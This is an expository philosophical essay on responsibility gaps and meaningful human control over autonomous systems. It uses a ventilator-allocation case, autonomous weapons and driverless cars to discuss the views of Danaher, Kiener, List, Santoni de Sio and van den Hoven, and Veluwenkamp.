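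Sparrow argues that something is wrong when nobody is responsible, because a human who did what the weapon did would face a charge of war crimes. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, call this reasoning the "anthropomorphic mistake". They think a machine that cannot respond to moral reasons is more like a young child than an adult, and there may be no one to blame when a young child causes harm. The comparison does not entirely remove the worry, though, because people usually then ask who was supposed to be watching the child.

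### Four things that may be missing

Suppose the program misjudged Paul's chances because it treated an old scan of his lungs as a new one. Santoni de Sio and his co-author Giulio Mecacci distinguish four gaps that might then exist, which Da Silva summarises:

| Gap | What is missing | In Paul's case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone to blame | Nobody did anything bad enough to deserve blame for his death |
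| Moral accountability | People's ability to reflect on their own conduct and explain other people's | The doctor cannot explain to his family why she and her colleagues relied on the program |
| Public accountability | Reasons that people can obtain for a decision | The hospital cannot tell an inquiry why the program chose Nora |
| Active responsibility | People's understanding of how their actions relate to what the technology does | The engineers do not realise that they should have checked how the program handles old scans |

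The culpability and accountability gaps concern what people can do about Paul's death afterwards. Only the active responsibility gap is forward-looking, since it exists before anyone is harmed and makes harm more likely. It is therefore the only one of the four that comes close to an agency gap. But the engineers' ignorance is not an agency gap, because somebody could tell them what to check.

The "obligation gap" is a closer match. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, notes that a 2020 report for the European Commission on driverless vehicles lists this gap, in which nobody has a duty to make sure that the machine avoids or minimises harm. If that is only because no one has assigned the duty, a regulator or a manager can still do so. An obligation gap is an agency gap only if no person or organisation could carry out the duty.

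Da Silva objects to grouping Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's four problems under one heading, because they have different causes and need different remedies. A program that printed the reasons for its choices would help the inquiry into Paul's death, but it would not give his family anyone to blame. Da Silva would reserve the term "responsibility gap" for the mismatch between theories of responsibility and people's intuitions.

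### Are responsibility gaps possible?

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think there are no responsibility gaps at all. They define one as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, yet it is impossible to blame any human being for it. They then argue that this description is incoherent:

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
2. If there is a reason to do something, it is possible to do it.
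3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone.
4. So blame cannot be both fitting and impossible.

People who reject the principle that "ought" implies "can" will probably also reject the similar claim that a reason implies the ability to act on it. There is also no contradiction if people can fittingly blame the artificial agent itself, because the definition rules out only the possibility of blaming a human being. Such blame could be fitting for an airline, but this is hard to believe of a ventilator program.

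Even if the argument succeeds against this definition, it does not refute Da Silva's. The implications of a theory of responsibility can conflict with what people strongly feel, but it is still disputed whether the theory or the feeling is mistaken.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the feeling is usually mistaken, for two reasons. People tend to forget that something terrible can happen without anyone deserving blame for it. They also overlook people who are indirectly to blame. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he is still to blame because he could have decided not to drive. With machines and organisations, the person who could have prevented the harm is often someone else, far from where it happened. In the paper's example, the machine operators have an excuse when a factory worker is injured, but the safety officers have none because they never installed the safeguard that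 would have prevented the injury.

The paper calls people such as the safety officers *enablers*. They include designers, manufacturers and regulators. A fully autonomous machine has enablers but no operators. Paul's family should ask who let the program accept an old scan without checking its date. Blaming enablers also prevents managers from avoiding blame by leaving choices to a machine. If they install a program for that reason, they are to blame for installing it.

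### Control gaps and the duty of moral control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose replacing the responsibility gap with the *control gap*. An agent has a control gap if the causal control it exercises falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A drunk driver has a control gap because he cannot recognise and act on moral reasons well enough to drive safely. A sober and careful driver who hits someone because the sun dazzled her may have no control gap, even if the accident is just as terrible.

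Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use risk to decide how much control is enough, because machines and people may need to meet different standards. On their account, an agent has a control gap if the risk it poses to others is morally unacceptable for an agent of its kind. They argue that machines may have to meet a higher standard than people, since people may forgive a flaw that is part of being human but not a similar flaw in a machine that its makers could have fixed. This is their reply to other philosophers, who took the account to mean that a machine is acceptable as soon as it makes fewer mistakes than people do.

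A control gap, unlike a gap in blame, can exist before anyone is hurt. The ventilator program had one as soon as it could mistake an old scan for a new one, whether or not any patient ever had an old scan. People can therefore find and close control gaps in advance, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that they have a *duty of moral control* to do so. They call it a second-order obligation, which makes it the same kind of duty as Marcus's duty to prevent dilemmas. Machines that are not moral agents cannot have this duty, so it falls on their enablers.

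The paper describes four ways to discharge it:

- **Making the artificial agent a moral agent.** This is more realistic for organisations than for machines. A company that has grown too fast for its management structure, for example, can reorganise itself so that it responds to moral reasons again.
- **Giving people meaningful human control.** The hospital could let a doctor who understands the program reverse its choice.
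- **Safety engineering.** This reduces the risk, so that the machine needs less moral control. Engineers can prevent an error by making the program reject undated scans, or limit the damage by keeping a hand-operated pump at each bed.
- **Social control.** Regulators or professional bodies can restrict where and how people use the machine, just as they may require drones to keep away from built-up areas. They could forbid hospitals to use the program on children if nobody has tested it on them.

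If none of these reduces the risk enough, the enablers can still decide not to put the program into use. The duty of moral control is therefore itself unlikely to be impossible to fulfil, although somebody has to decide which enabler must do what.

The duty covers how the hospital should deal with mistakes such as the one about the scan. But suppose the program makes no mistakes and poses no unacceptable risk. It must still give the ventilator to either Nora or Paul, and one of them will die. Closing every control gap does not show that a machine may make this choice.

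### Comparing machines with organisations

List takes responsibility gaps more seriously and compares machines with organisations. He counts something as an intentional agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that set its goals, and the ability to act on both. A company or a sophisticated robot can meet these conditions, but that doesn't automatically make either one a moral agent.

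If machines are agents, the people who design, authorise and operate them may not be responsible for everything they do. List compares a machine's designers to parents, who help shape their children but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults. He thinks people are responsible for a machine's action only if they knowingly and willingly carried it out as operators, authorised it as owners or regulators, or designed the system. If all of these people did their jobs conscientiously, their combined responsibility may be less than a human being would bear for the same action.

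List finds the same responsibility gap in the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster, where the inquiry blamed sloppiness throughout the ferry company but the courts found no individual responsible to a degree that seemed appropriate. He thinks holding the company itself responsible could have avoided the gap. By analogy, he suggests that regulators should permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have made the systems moral agents or an arrangement transfers liability to someone else.

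The comparison with companies has limits. A company acts through its members, so punishing or reforming it can change what those people do. List himself notes that people make up a group but only cause a machine to behave as it does. It is also unclear what holding a ventilator program responsible would achieve for Paul's family. In practice, the hospital would have to transfer liability. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object that this settles who is responsible without fixing the machine's lack of control. For example, an insurer could compensate the family while the program went on misreading scans.

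Responsibility for a machine can also be hard to assign just because so many people worked on it, which is usually called the problem of many hands. Da Silva warns against equating this problem with a responsibility gap, because some gaps arise in groups as small as a three-person committee.

### Too much responsibility instead of too little

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that machines create an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. He focuses on answerability, where a person is answerable if others can sensibly ask them to justify what they did. He proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. He calls this *strict moral answerability* because the person need not have been at fault.

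Kiener illustrates it with Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through pure bad luck. The driver took every precaution, but he caused the death and, like all drivers, had a duty to guard against accidents. On Kiener's account, the child's parents may therefore ask the driver for an answer. His answer can be as short as "I did my best, but I failed, and that failure was beyond my control", but he should not just say that the death was bad luck and had nothing to do with him.

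Kiener supports this with a point from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you have good reason to take your children to the beach today but cannot, the reason remains, and you should do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow. The driver failed to keep the child safe, and Kiener thinks the next best thing includes answering to the parents. Walking away would show them disrespect and so harm them further.

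Kiener offers strict answerability as the best explanation of what the driver ought to do, not as a proven fact. It is a more plausible explanation than that decent people show compassion to the bereaved. A passer-by who saw the accident should also show compassion, but the parents could not demand the same answer from a passer-by as from the driver.

When a machine acts, many people are in the driver's position. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software for a driverless car that speeds up when the road looks clear. Dan, who owns the car, fits tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. The software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road, and the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are both answerable for the whole crash, because being answerable does not come in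 degrees, although someone who contributed more may be under a stronger obligation to answer.

If testers, regulators and interface designers also contributed, they are answerable too. Kiener thinks this creates a practical dilemma, because there are too many people to hold them all answerable, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. One way out is for somebody to step forward. Kiener and David Enoch have argued that people can make themselves responsible for something by declaring that they are. Critics reply that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. But if Kiener is right about strict answerability, the person who steps forward doesn't need to, because she was already answerable and is only giving others permission to turn to her first. The head of the hospital's intensive care unit could do this for Paul's family.

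Kiener also argues that a fair practice of answering would leave no general need for blame, though blame may be appropriate if the answers reveal that someone was at fault. He leaves it to those who believe in responsibility gaps to explain what else is missing. Paul's family might say that an explanation is missing. Everyone involved could sincerely tell them "I did my best", and they still would not know why the program chose Nora. Kiener accepts that being answerable does not require a detailed explanation, so his account could close the gap in moral accountability but leave the gap in public accountability open.

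His account also assumes that people had a duty to guard against the harm before it happened. In an obligation gap nobody would have such a duty, so nobody would meet his condition for being answerable.

### Danaher's case for leaving some gaps open

Matthias, Sparrow and Kiener all assume that it is good for people to take responsibility, but Danaher argues that this is not always true. He is concerned with *tragic choices*, in which any decision sacrifices one of several competing moral obligations or values and leaves a moral residue. One of his main examples is the allocation of ventilators early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

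Following Tessman, Danaher gives two reasons to think such choices are common. Values such as freedom and equality do not seem to reduce to a single scale, so getting more of one does not make up for losing the other. And each person is unique, so saving Nora does not cancel what the doctor owed to Paul. Philosophers who deny that moral dilemmas exist will reject this. Danaher replies that they need not agree with him about morality, because the choice is a burden if the doctor thinks she may have wronged Paul.

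He describes three ways of coping with the burden. In one, which he calls *illusionism*, the doctor convinces herself that there was no real conflict. She might calculate how many years of healthy life each patient would gain, find that Nora would gain more, and conclude that she owed Paul nothing. This lets her sleep and go on making decisions. But she may be deceiving herself, and the illusion may collapse after she makes the same choice a tenth time.

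With *delegation*, the doctor passes the choice to someone else, such as a triage committee. The committee may be more impartial than she is and better able to bear the strain, but delegation only shifts the burden to them. Danaher compares this to Facebook's use of people to review violent and abusive posts. The reviewers spare other users from seeing the posts but suffer themselves. A doctor who always delegates may also lose the ability to make moral decisions.

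His last option is *responsibilisation*, in which the doctor makes the choice and accepts responsibility for it. This is honest and exercises her moral judgement, but she may suffer badly from guilt, and Paul's family may blame her for resolving a conflict that had no right answer.

Danaher argues that delegating a choice to a machine can be less burdensome than delegating it to people. The program would relieve the doctor of the choice without passing the distress on to a committee, because he assumes that machines do not suffer as people do. But the hospital gets this benefit only if nobody then has to take responsibility for the choice. If the doctor still thought it was her job to choose between Nora and Paul, or if the family still held her responsible for the result, she would be no better off. He therefore concludes that in such cases people should welcome the responsibility gap and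 not try to fill it.

He limits the argument to tragic choices where people have good grounds to think that the machine is reliable and takes account of the competing values. He also requires that people make enough hard decisions themselves to keep developing their moral judgement.

### Objections to Danaher

If Nora and Paul have equally strong claims, the doctor could toss a coin, and no one would have to build a machine. Danaher agrees that lotteries are sometimes the best solution. He thinks machines are more useful when the claims are unequal or there is too much to consider, as when a health service divides its budget among many hospitals. This reply is reasonable, but the machine must then weigh the patients' claims, and people need to know whether it weighs them well.

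Ezio Di Nucci argues that delegating a choice does not reduce the delegator's responsibility. Danaher discusses a version of this argument in which managers let a machine allocate a hospital's resources. The managers would have been responsible if they had allocated the resources themselves, so it is hard to see why using a machine should excuse them. Danaher answers that the decision to delegate is morally distant from the choice that follows. For example, two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a field are responsible for asking, but not for where the arbitrator draws the boundary. He adds that people should not be held responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice, whoever makes it.

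The farmers' case does not fully support Danaher, because the farmers can ask the arbitrator to justify the boundary. He also argues that it is unfair to blame anyone for how a tragic choice turns out, but if so, people should stop blaming doctors, and they could do that without a machine. The machine's remaining advantage would be that it spares the doctor distress. Danaher could reply that the habit of blaming people is hard to break, and he suggests that machines might help, but he gives no evidence that they would.

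Danaher also considers *agency laundering*, which is hiding one's part in an outcome by handing the decision to someone or something else. Facebook, for example, denied responsibility for antisemitic advertising categories by citing the complexity of its algorithm. He argues that people should openly discuss whether a choice is really tragic before they delegate it. If delegation later causes serious, unexpected harm, a social insurance fund could compensate the victims without making any individual liable.

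This safeguard matters because people like to delegate. Danaher cites research on *automation bias*, the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendations to save mental effort, as evidence that delegation appeals to people. The research does support that claim, but people who defer to save effort will delegate ordinary choices as well as the tragic ones Danaher has in mind.

The last objection Danaher discusses is that a machine may make the burden heavier. When engineers build a program to share out ventilators, they may have to decide exactly how much a patient's age counts, which a doctor can leave vague. Similarly, researchers found that software American courts used to predict reoffending could not satisfy every reasonable standard of fairness at once, which forced people to confront a conflict that judges could ignore. Danaher replies that engineers can also build opaque systems, which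 combine many factors without revealing how much each one counts, and that opacity is sometimes an advantage.

That reply is hard to reconcile with his requirement that people have good grounds to trust how a machine handles the competing values. Engineers can test an opaque program by giving it thousands of invented patients and examining its choices. But if the tests show that it consistently passes over patients in their eighties, the hospital again bears the burden of deciding whether that is acceptable.

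### Preventing deaths and answering for them

Danaher mainly considers the burden a tragic choice places on the person who makes it. The patients and their families also have claims, and these are central to the ethics of *autonomised harming*, in which an algorithm rather than a person decides whether to harm people and whom to harm.

Suppose that during an epidemic, doctors' mistaken choices would kill 100 people and a program's would kill 60, but someone could be held responsible only for the 100 deaths. Sparrow's premise, applied to medicine, would rule the program out. That seems perverse. Being able to hold someone responsible for violating patients' rights matters largely because those rights matter, and fewer of them would be violated if the program chose. If the number of deaths would be the same either way, it would be better to have someone who could be held responsible. Accountability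 is therefore a reason against delegating the choice, but a large enough reduction in deaths can outweigh it.

Comparing 60 deaths with 100 is complicated because some of the 60 might have lived if doctors had made the choices. The lower total will not comfort their families. The hospital owes them something, and it can provide part of it without finding anyone to blame. People can owe compensation because they caused a harm or benefited from the system that caused it. Danaher's insurance fund could therefore compensate the families even if there is a culpability gap, though it could not give them an explanation.

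Danaher recommends machines partly because they feel no distress, but this is also a reason to distrust them with tragic choices. A good doctor finds the choice between Nora and Paul hard because she understands what each stands to lose and wants to get it right. If her distress is part of taking the two patients seriously, a program that feels nothing lacks something they might reasonably want in whoever decides between them. The objection is weaker when the program saves many more lives, since most patients would presumably prefer a better chance of survival, and strongest when the program is no better than the doctor and its only advantage is to spare her feelings.

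Delegating a wrong act to a program does not make it permissible. Suppose that Paul is already on the ventilator when Nora arrives. Many people think it would be worse for a doctor to take it away from him than not to have given it to him. If removing it is worse only because of what it would show about the doctor, the same act by a program might not be wrong, and the hospital could avoid wrongdoing by letting the program do it. But Paul has the same claim to the ventilator whoever disconnects it. The rules for the program should therefore be based on what patients are owed, not on the character or intentions of the agent who treats them.

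### What the hospital can hand over

Danaher's argument covers Paul's death only if it resulted from a tragic choice. If he died because the program used an old scan, nobody faced a conflict between two strong claims. The program made an error that its enablers had a duty to prevent, and they had that duty even if the choice would have been tragic with correct data. From outside, the two cases look the same, since in both Nora gets the ventilator and Paul dies. The hospital can tell them apart only if it records the data the program used and can work out how the data affected the result. This is a strong reason against the opaque systems that Danaher is willing to accept.

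The hospital can therefore give the program the task of choosing between patients without giving it the duty to treat them fairly. A program that is not a moral agent cannot have that duty, so assigning it to the program would leave nobody with the duty. Somebody must still decide which patients the program may compare, check its choices for errors, answer to the families and withdraw the program if it fails. If nobody can do these things, the hospital should not let the program choose, even if the doctors would prefer not to make the decision themselves.

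## Setting out what meaningful human control requires

"Meaningful human control" is the usual name for the control that people should keep over a system like the ventilator program. The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in a debate about weapons that select and attack targets on their own. The group started from the premises that people broadly reject machines using force with no human control at all, and that someone who presses a fire button in response to a computer prompt, without understanding the situation, doesn't really control the weapon.

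These premises do not specify what would be enough. Roff and Moyes, in a 2016 briefing paper for Article 36, treat the word "meaningful" mainly as a sign that governments and others still have to define the concept together. They also leave open how far a person can be from an attack, in distance or time, and still control it. *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*, an article by the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, lists the factors Roff and Moyes think essential: predictable and reliable technology, transparent systems, accurate information for users, time for people to intervene, and mechanisms for accountability.

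States discuss these weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019 they endorsed the principle that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force. Amoroso and Tamburrini write in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems* that states agree on no more than this, because even those that want to require meaningful human control disagree about what it is. The United States and some other influential countries are wary of the term because they fear it could invite scrutiny of their armed forces. By October 2026 the talks had produced no binding treaty. A group of government experts, which works by consensus, is due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026 on what an agreement might contain.

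### Why being present or causing the outcome is not enough

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to supply the missing theory. They begin with people who are "in the loop" and seem to be in control, but whose presence makes no real difference. A soldier at a console may be able to affect part of an operation, but not the part that matters morally. Or her job may be to press a button whenever a light comes on, without the information or the options to do anything else.

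Meaningful human control also requires more than intentionally causing the outcome. A commander who launches a weapon contributes heavily to the deaths that follow, but if he wrongly believes that the weapon can recognise civilians, he doesn't control whether civilians die. Holding him legally responsible would not give him that control. He might have to pay compensation, because some forms of liability require little more than a causal link. But criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and opportunity, and without these it would be unfair and difficult to convict him.

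Scholars disagree about how directly a human must control an attack. Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell think an operator must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Mark Roorda argues that a commander can keep enough control by following NATO's targeting procedures before launching the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can control a weapon from a distance, but deny that following a procedure guarantees control. Before deploying an autonomous weapon, a general would have to judge its accuracy, whether it could comply with the law of war where it would be used, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether anyone could switch it off in time. A general may be unable to make these judgments even if the rules require them.

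### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take their starting point from a theory about people. In 1998 the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza asked what kind of control someone needs over an action to be responsible for it. They thought people could be responsible even if earlier causes fully explain what they do. What matters is *guidance control*, which has two parts:

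- The process that leads to the action is **moderately reasons-responsive**.
- The process is the agent's **own**.

The process that leads a person to act, which Fischer and Ravizza call a mechanism, may be deliberation or a habit. As Veluwenkamp (2022) explains, it is responsive enough if it would let the person recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances and lead them to act on some of those reasons. Suppose a man with severe agoraphobia sees someone collapse in the street. He recognises a strong reason to go out and help, but his phobia stops him. His lazy neighbour also stays indoors, but would have gone out if the person had been a friend. The neighbour could respond to reasons and is therefore responsible for not helping, but the man with agoraphobia is not.

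To own the process, a person must have taken responsibility for it. She must believe that her decisions affect the world and that other people may react to her morally because of this, and she must have evidence for both beliefs. Brainwashing can leave someone able to respond to reasons but acting through a process that somebody else put there. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made the method her own, so she is still responsible for the result.

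Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory by treating a machine as part of the process through which people act. Reasons-responsiveness becomes the tracking condition, and ownership becomes the tracing condition. Ownership is harder to extend because a person's habits are theirs alone, while a drone has designers, programmers, commanders and operators.

### Tracking

A thermometer tracks the temperature of a room because its reading would differ if the temperature did. To make this idea precise, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you watch Roger Federer win the Wimbledon final on television. You don't know that rain has interrupted this year's match and the BBC is showing last year's final instead. Play later resumes, and Federer wins again. Your belief that he is this year's champion is true and you had good reason to hold it,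 but you didn't know it, because you would have believed it even if he had lost.

Nozick therefore held that someone knows a proposition P only if P is true, the person believes it, and two subjunctive conditionals hold, which are claims about what would happen in other situations:

- If P were false, the person would not believe P.
- If P were true, the person would believe P.

The second conditional is not redundant, because it also covers situations that differ slightly from the actual one but where P is still true. For a weapon, P might be "there are children at the target". The weapon's sensors track this fact if they would detect children if any were there, and would not report children if there were none.

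A program that tells wolves from huskies shows how a system can fail this test while seeming to work. The program learned from photographs in which most of the wolves, but not the huskies, stood in snow, so it learned to look for snow. It answers as follows:

| Photograph | Correct answer | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | Wolf | Wolf |
| Husky on grass | Husky | Husky |
| Husky in snow | Husky | Wolf |
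| Wolf on grass | Wolf | Husky |

A perfect record in the cases that have come up is not enough for tracking. If engineers test the program on 50 wolves in snow and 50 huskies on grass, it gets every answer right. If they add 50 huskies in snow and 50 wolves on grass, its score falls to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Both conditionals were false even when the score was perfect, because the program would call some huskies wolves and would miss some wolves.

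The system must also respond to people's reasons. Suppose a farmer connects an improved version of the program, which gets all four kinds of photograph right, to a siren that scares wolves away from her sheep. One night a husky attacks the flock. The program correctly identifies it as a husky, so the siren stays silent. The program has tracked the facts about the animal but not the farmer's reason for installing the program, which was to protect her sheep.

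Under the full condition, a decision-making system must be demonstrably and verifiably responsive to the relevant human moral reasons, however many devices or layers of software separate people from its effects. These reasons need not be the operator's. A driverless car that does not exceed the speed limit even when its passenger asks it to can still be under human control, because it responds to the reasons of the people who made the traffic laws.

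### Tracing

A drunk driver's responsibility for a crash traces back to his earlier choice to drink. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, it would trace back to that person instead. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this reasoning to cases that involve several people and a machine. Their tracing condition requires at least one human, among those who design or use the system, who meets both of these requirements:

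- (a) The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and the possible effects of using it.
- (b) The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately react to them morally because of those effects and their own role.

They illustrate it with a weapon whose programmers know its limits. Suppose the programmers know that it sometimes mistakes farm tools for rifles in poor light, but do not feel responsible for how the army uses it, because they assume the commander will decide that properly. The commander accepts that the decision is his, but he has had too little training and overestimates the weapon. One evening he deploys it near a village, and it kills two farmers.

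| | Understands the weapon's limits | Accepts responsibility for its use |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Yes | No |
| Commander | No | Yes |

The programmers and the commander together have everything that tracing requires, but no single person has all of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that the weapon was not under meaningful human control and that there is arguably a responsibility gap. Better training for the commander would have closed the gap.

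The words "in a position to understand" make the verdict less certain. If the commander had a manual that described the fault but never opened it, he was in a position to understand the weapon, so the condition would be satisfied and he would be to blame for the farmers' deaths. If nobody had told him about the fault or given him a way to find out, he was not in that position. The definition does not specify how easy the information must be to get.

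Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intend tracing to identify someone to blame, but also to ensure that there are people able and motivated to prevent harm. Yet (a) and (b) do not require the power to act. An engineer could meet both requirements by fully understanding the weapon and knowing that people would hold her responsible, and still have no authority to stop the army from using it. Veluwenkamp's version of the condition adds that the person must have the mental and physical capacities that their role demands. This is an improvement, but the person also needs the authority to change or stop what the system does.

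### Proximal and distal reasons

Tracking requires a system to respond to relevant reasons, but a single action can have many. Mecacci and Santoni De Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, examine this problem in cars that can switch between manual and automated driving. They arrange reasons on a scale from *proximal* to *distal*. Proximal reasons are usually simpler and closer in time to the action. If a car steers right, for example, the most proximal reason may be that the driver intends to leave the motorway. She intends this because she is going home, and she is going home because she wants an early night before work. Each of these reasons is more distal than the one before.

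Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, reports a simple rule that they propose for such a car:

1. Respond to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Among the reasons that pass this test, respond to the most proximal.

In their example, Lucy is on her way home and wants to drive manually. This doesn't conflict with any more distal reason, so the car hands over control. A few minutes later, its sensors detect an obstruction, and Lucy isn't slowing down. Now her wish to drive conflicts with the more distal reason of safety, so the car takes control back and prevents a collision. The example shows why a car that sometimes overrides its driver may be under better human control than one that never does.

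The rule works less well when people change their minds. Suppose Lucy is going home for an early night but decides on the way to visit a friend. A car that strictly followed the rule would still take her home, because the early night is the more distal reason. It should instead treat the visit as a new plan. More generally, a distal reason is not always more important than a proximal one. Mecacci and Santoni De Sio accept that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should track.

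### Which reasons count, and whose they are

Veluwenkamp objects that intentions and plans are not reasons. He distinguishes *motivating reasons*, for which people act, from *normative reasons*, which are facts that count in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason, but she has no normative reason if the day stays dry. Both kinds of reason can be proximal or distal, so the proximal-distal scale does not determine whether a car should track motivating or normative reasons.

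He argues that tracking must concern normative reasons, because guidance control does. A drug addict has motivating reasons for taking the drug, since she wants it and believes it will give her a high. But she lacks control because she cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping. A machine that responded only to people's desires and beliefs could similarly fail to respond to good reasons.

Kozlovski doubts that this is right for every system. Suppose a gambling addict tells his car to drive him to a casino, where he will lose the money he has saved for his child's education. He has strong normative reasons not to go, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. A defender of Veluwenkamp could answer that people's right to make their own choices is also a normative reason, which the car should take into account. Designers could also decide that the car must consider road safety but not the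 purpose of a journey.

The other ambiguity is whose reasons a system tracks. An *agent-neutral* reason applies to everyone. If a crash would cause suffering, the driver, the engineer and the regulator all have a reason to prevent it. An *agent-relative* reason depends on who someone is, as when you have a reason to visit a woman because she is your mother. According to classical utilitarianism, all moral reasons are agent-neutral. If so, a car that responds to the driver's normative reasons responds equally to the engineer's, so we cannot tell from tracking which of them controls the car or is responsible for it.

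Veluwenkamp describes three possible responses. Defenders of the account could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which means rejecting a popular family of moral theories. They could go back to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, but then they could no longer appeal to guidance control to support the account. Or they could use tracking only to judge how a system behaves, and tracing to identify who is responsible. Veluwenkamp prefers this last option, which is the most promising because it does not tie human control to a disputed moral theory.

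### Can a controlled system do wrong?

Suppose a commander knows that a weapon cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers but uses it anyway to win a battle. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think the weapon is under meaningful human control because it responds to the reasons she actually has, and she understands both the weapon and her own responsibility. They conclude that such control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

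An unlawful attack can still be under meaningful human control. The commander is guilty because she controlled the attack, and without her control the deaths might have been an accident. Protecting civilians also requires other rules, such as the laws of war.

This answer is harder to give if Veluwenkamp is right about normative reasons. The commander has no good reason to kill civilians, so a weapon that kills them for her fails to track normative reasons. The weapon would then not be under meaningful human control, even though it does exactly what she wants. The original definition is unclear here because it refers to the moral reasons relevant in the circumstances but allows the commander's bad reasons to count. It would be clearer to ask separately whether the weapon does what she intends and whether it responds to the reasons that ought to govern its use. In this case it does what she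 intends but does not respond to those reasons, and she is responsible for the deaths.

Other critics think the phrase is too ambiguous. It doesn't specify which humans need control, or whether they need it over a system's results, the data it learns from or the decision to use it. "Human control" could even mean control of the kind a human would exercise. A machine that weighed moral reasons as well as a good person does might then satisfy the tracking condition without anyone taking part in its decisions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that tracing still requires a human who understands the machine and their own responsibility. But that human could be a designer who left years ago, and their understanding is of little help if the machine has changed since then.

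People also want control for different purposes, and a person well placed to serve one may be badly placed to serve another. To prevent accidents, the person in control should be whoever is most likely to notice mistakes. Those who think it degrading for a machine to kill a person will want a human to make the final decision, even if that makes mistakes no less likely. A prisoner whose parole depends on an algorithm may want to challenge its assessment himself. Tracking and tracing mainly address safety and responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer them only as necessary conditions, so their account leaves room for further conditions for dignity or consent, but this means that a system that satisfies tracking and tracing may still be one nobody should use.

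### How much responsiveness is enough?

No system responds correctly in every possible situation, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require it to. They allow systems that work with probabilities, but say people must set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. A care robot, for example, should respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. A driverless car should always obey traffic laws and sometimes follow unwritten conventions, but it need not understand the laws of war.

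They give no method for setting the threshold, and guidance control does not provide one. For Fischer and Ravizza, a person can be responsible even if he would act on good reasons only in some circumstances, so the lazy neighbour has no excuse. But a weapon that would hold its fire for children only in some circumstances would be appalling. The standard for blaming a person is therefore too low for a machine's safety standard.

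Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's idea of a control gap is more useful here because it depends on whether the risk to other people is acceptable. One mistake in twenty may not matter if the husky program only sorts holiday photographs, but it does matter if a farmer uses the program to decide which animals to shoot. Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, but engineers can then test whether the system stays within that limit.

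### Can one person satisfy tracing in a large organisation?

Thousands of people may contribute to a driverless car, and none of them understands all of it. Tracing does not require anyone to have that complete understanding. Someone who knows what the car can do, where it fails and what harm it could cause may satisfy (a) without being able to read its code. The head of a testing programme could be that person if her staff report their results honestly. The case of the programmers and the commander shows that an organisation has to bring this knowledge to a person who also accepts responsibility, because it isn't enough for just anyone in the organisation to have it.

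In *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, Kuilman (2025) argues that this still doesn't settle whom an outcome should be traced to. He discusses Pavel Durov, the creator of the messaging app Telegram, whom French authorities decided to prosecute in 2024 for facilitating its users' crimes. No designer can foresee everything users will do, so an account based on knowledge needs a standard for what Durov *ought* to have known. Kuilman thinks any such standard raises further questions about what counts as enough evidence and whether the technology itself has shaped what people notice. A search engine, for instance, influences which documents its users regard as relevant.

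An account based on feeling responsible has a different problem, because designers who feel no responsibility for their creations would not count as responsible. Fischer and Ravizza argue that psychopaths are not moral agents because they cannot respond appropriately to moral reasons. Kuilman replies that "appropriately" needs a standard too. He turns to the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who linked a person's responsibility for injustice to how far they influence, benefit from and can change the social processes that produce it. By this standard, a company that profits from an app and could redesign it may be responsible for harm it did not foresee.

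Part of this criticism does not apply to the 2018 definition, because condition (b) is about understanding that other people may react, not about feeling responsible. A callous designer who knows that people will blame him for his app satisfies the condition. But in the weapon example, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven rely on the programmers' lack of feeling, saying that they "do not feel responsible", so their use of the condition is still open to Kuilman's objection.

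Young's criteria are also more convincing as an addition to tracing than as a replacement. A shareholder may profit from an app and have some influence over the company without knowing anything about how the app works. Her profits may give her a duty to press for improvements, but they don't give her control of the app. An organisation could use power and benefit to decide who ought to understand a system and answer for it, and then use tracing to check whether those people can do so.

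### Does opaque machine learning defeat the account?

Kozlovski adapts an example about hiring from Kevin Baum and colleagues. Herbert, a manager, uses a program that recommends rejecting an applicant called April. The program is biased against Black women, but it is accredited and does not reveal its reasoning, so Herbert reasonably trusts it and rejects April. It would be unfair to blame him for discrimination he could not detect. He can't explain why the program recommended rejecting her, and the decision doesn't express his values. He therefore seems not to be responsible in any of the usual senses.

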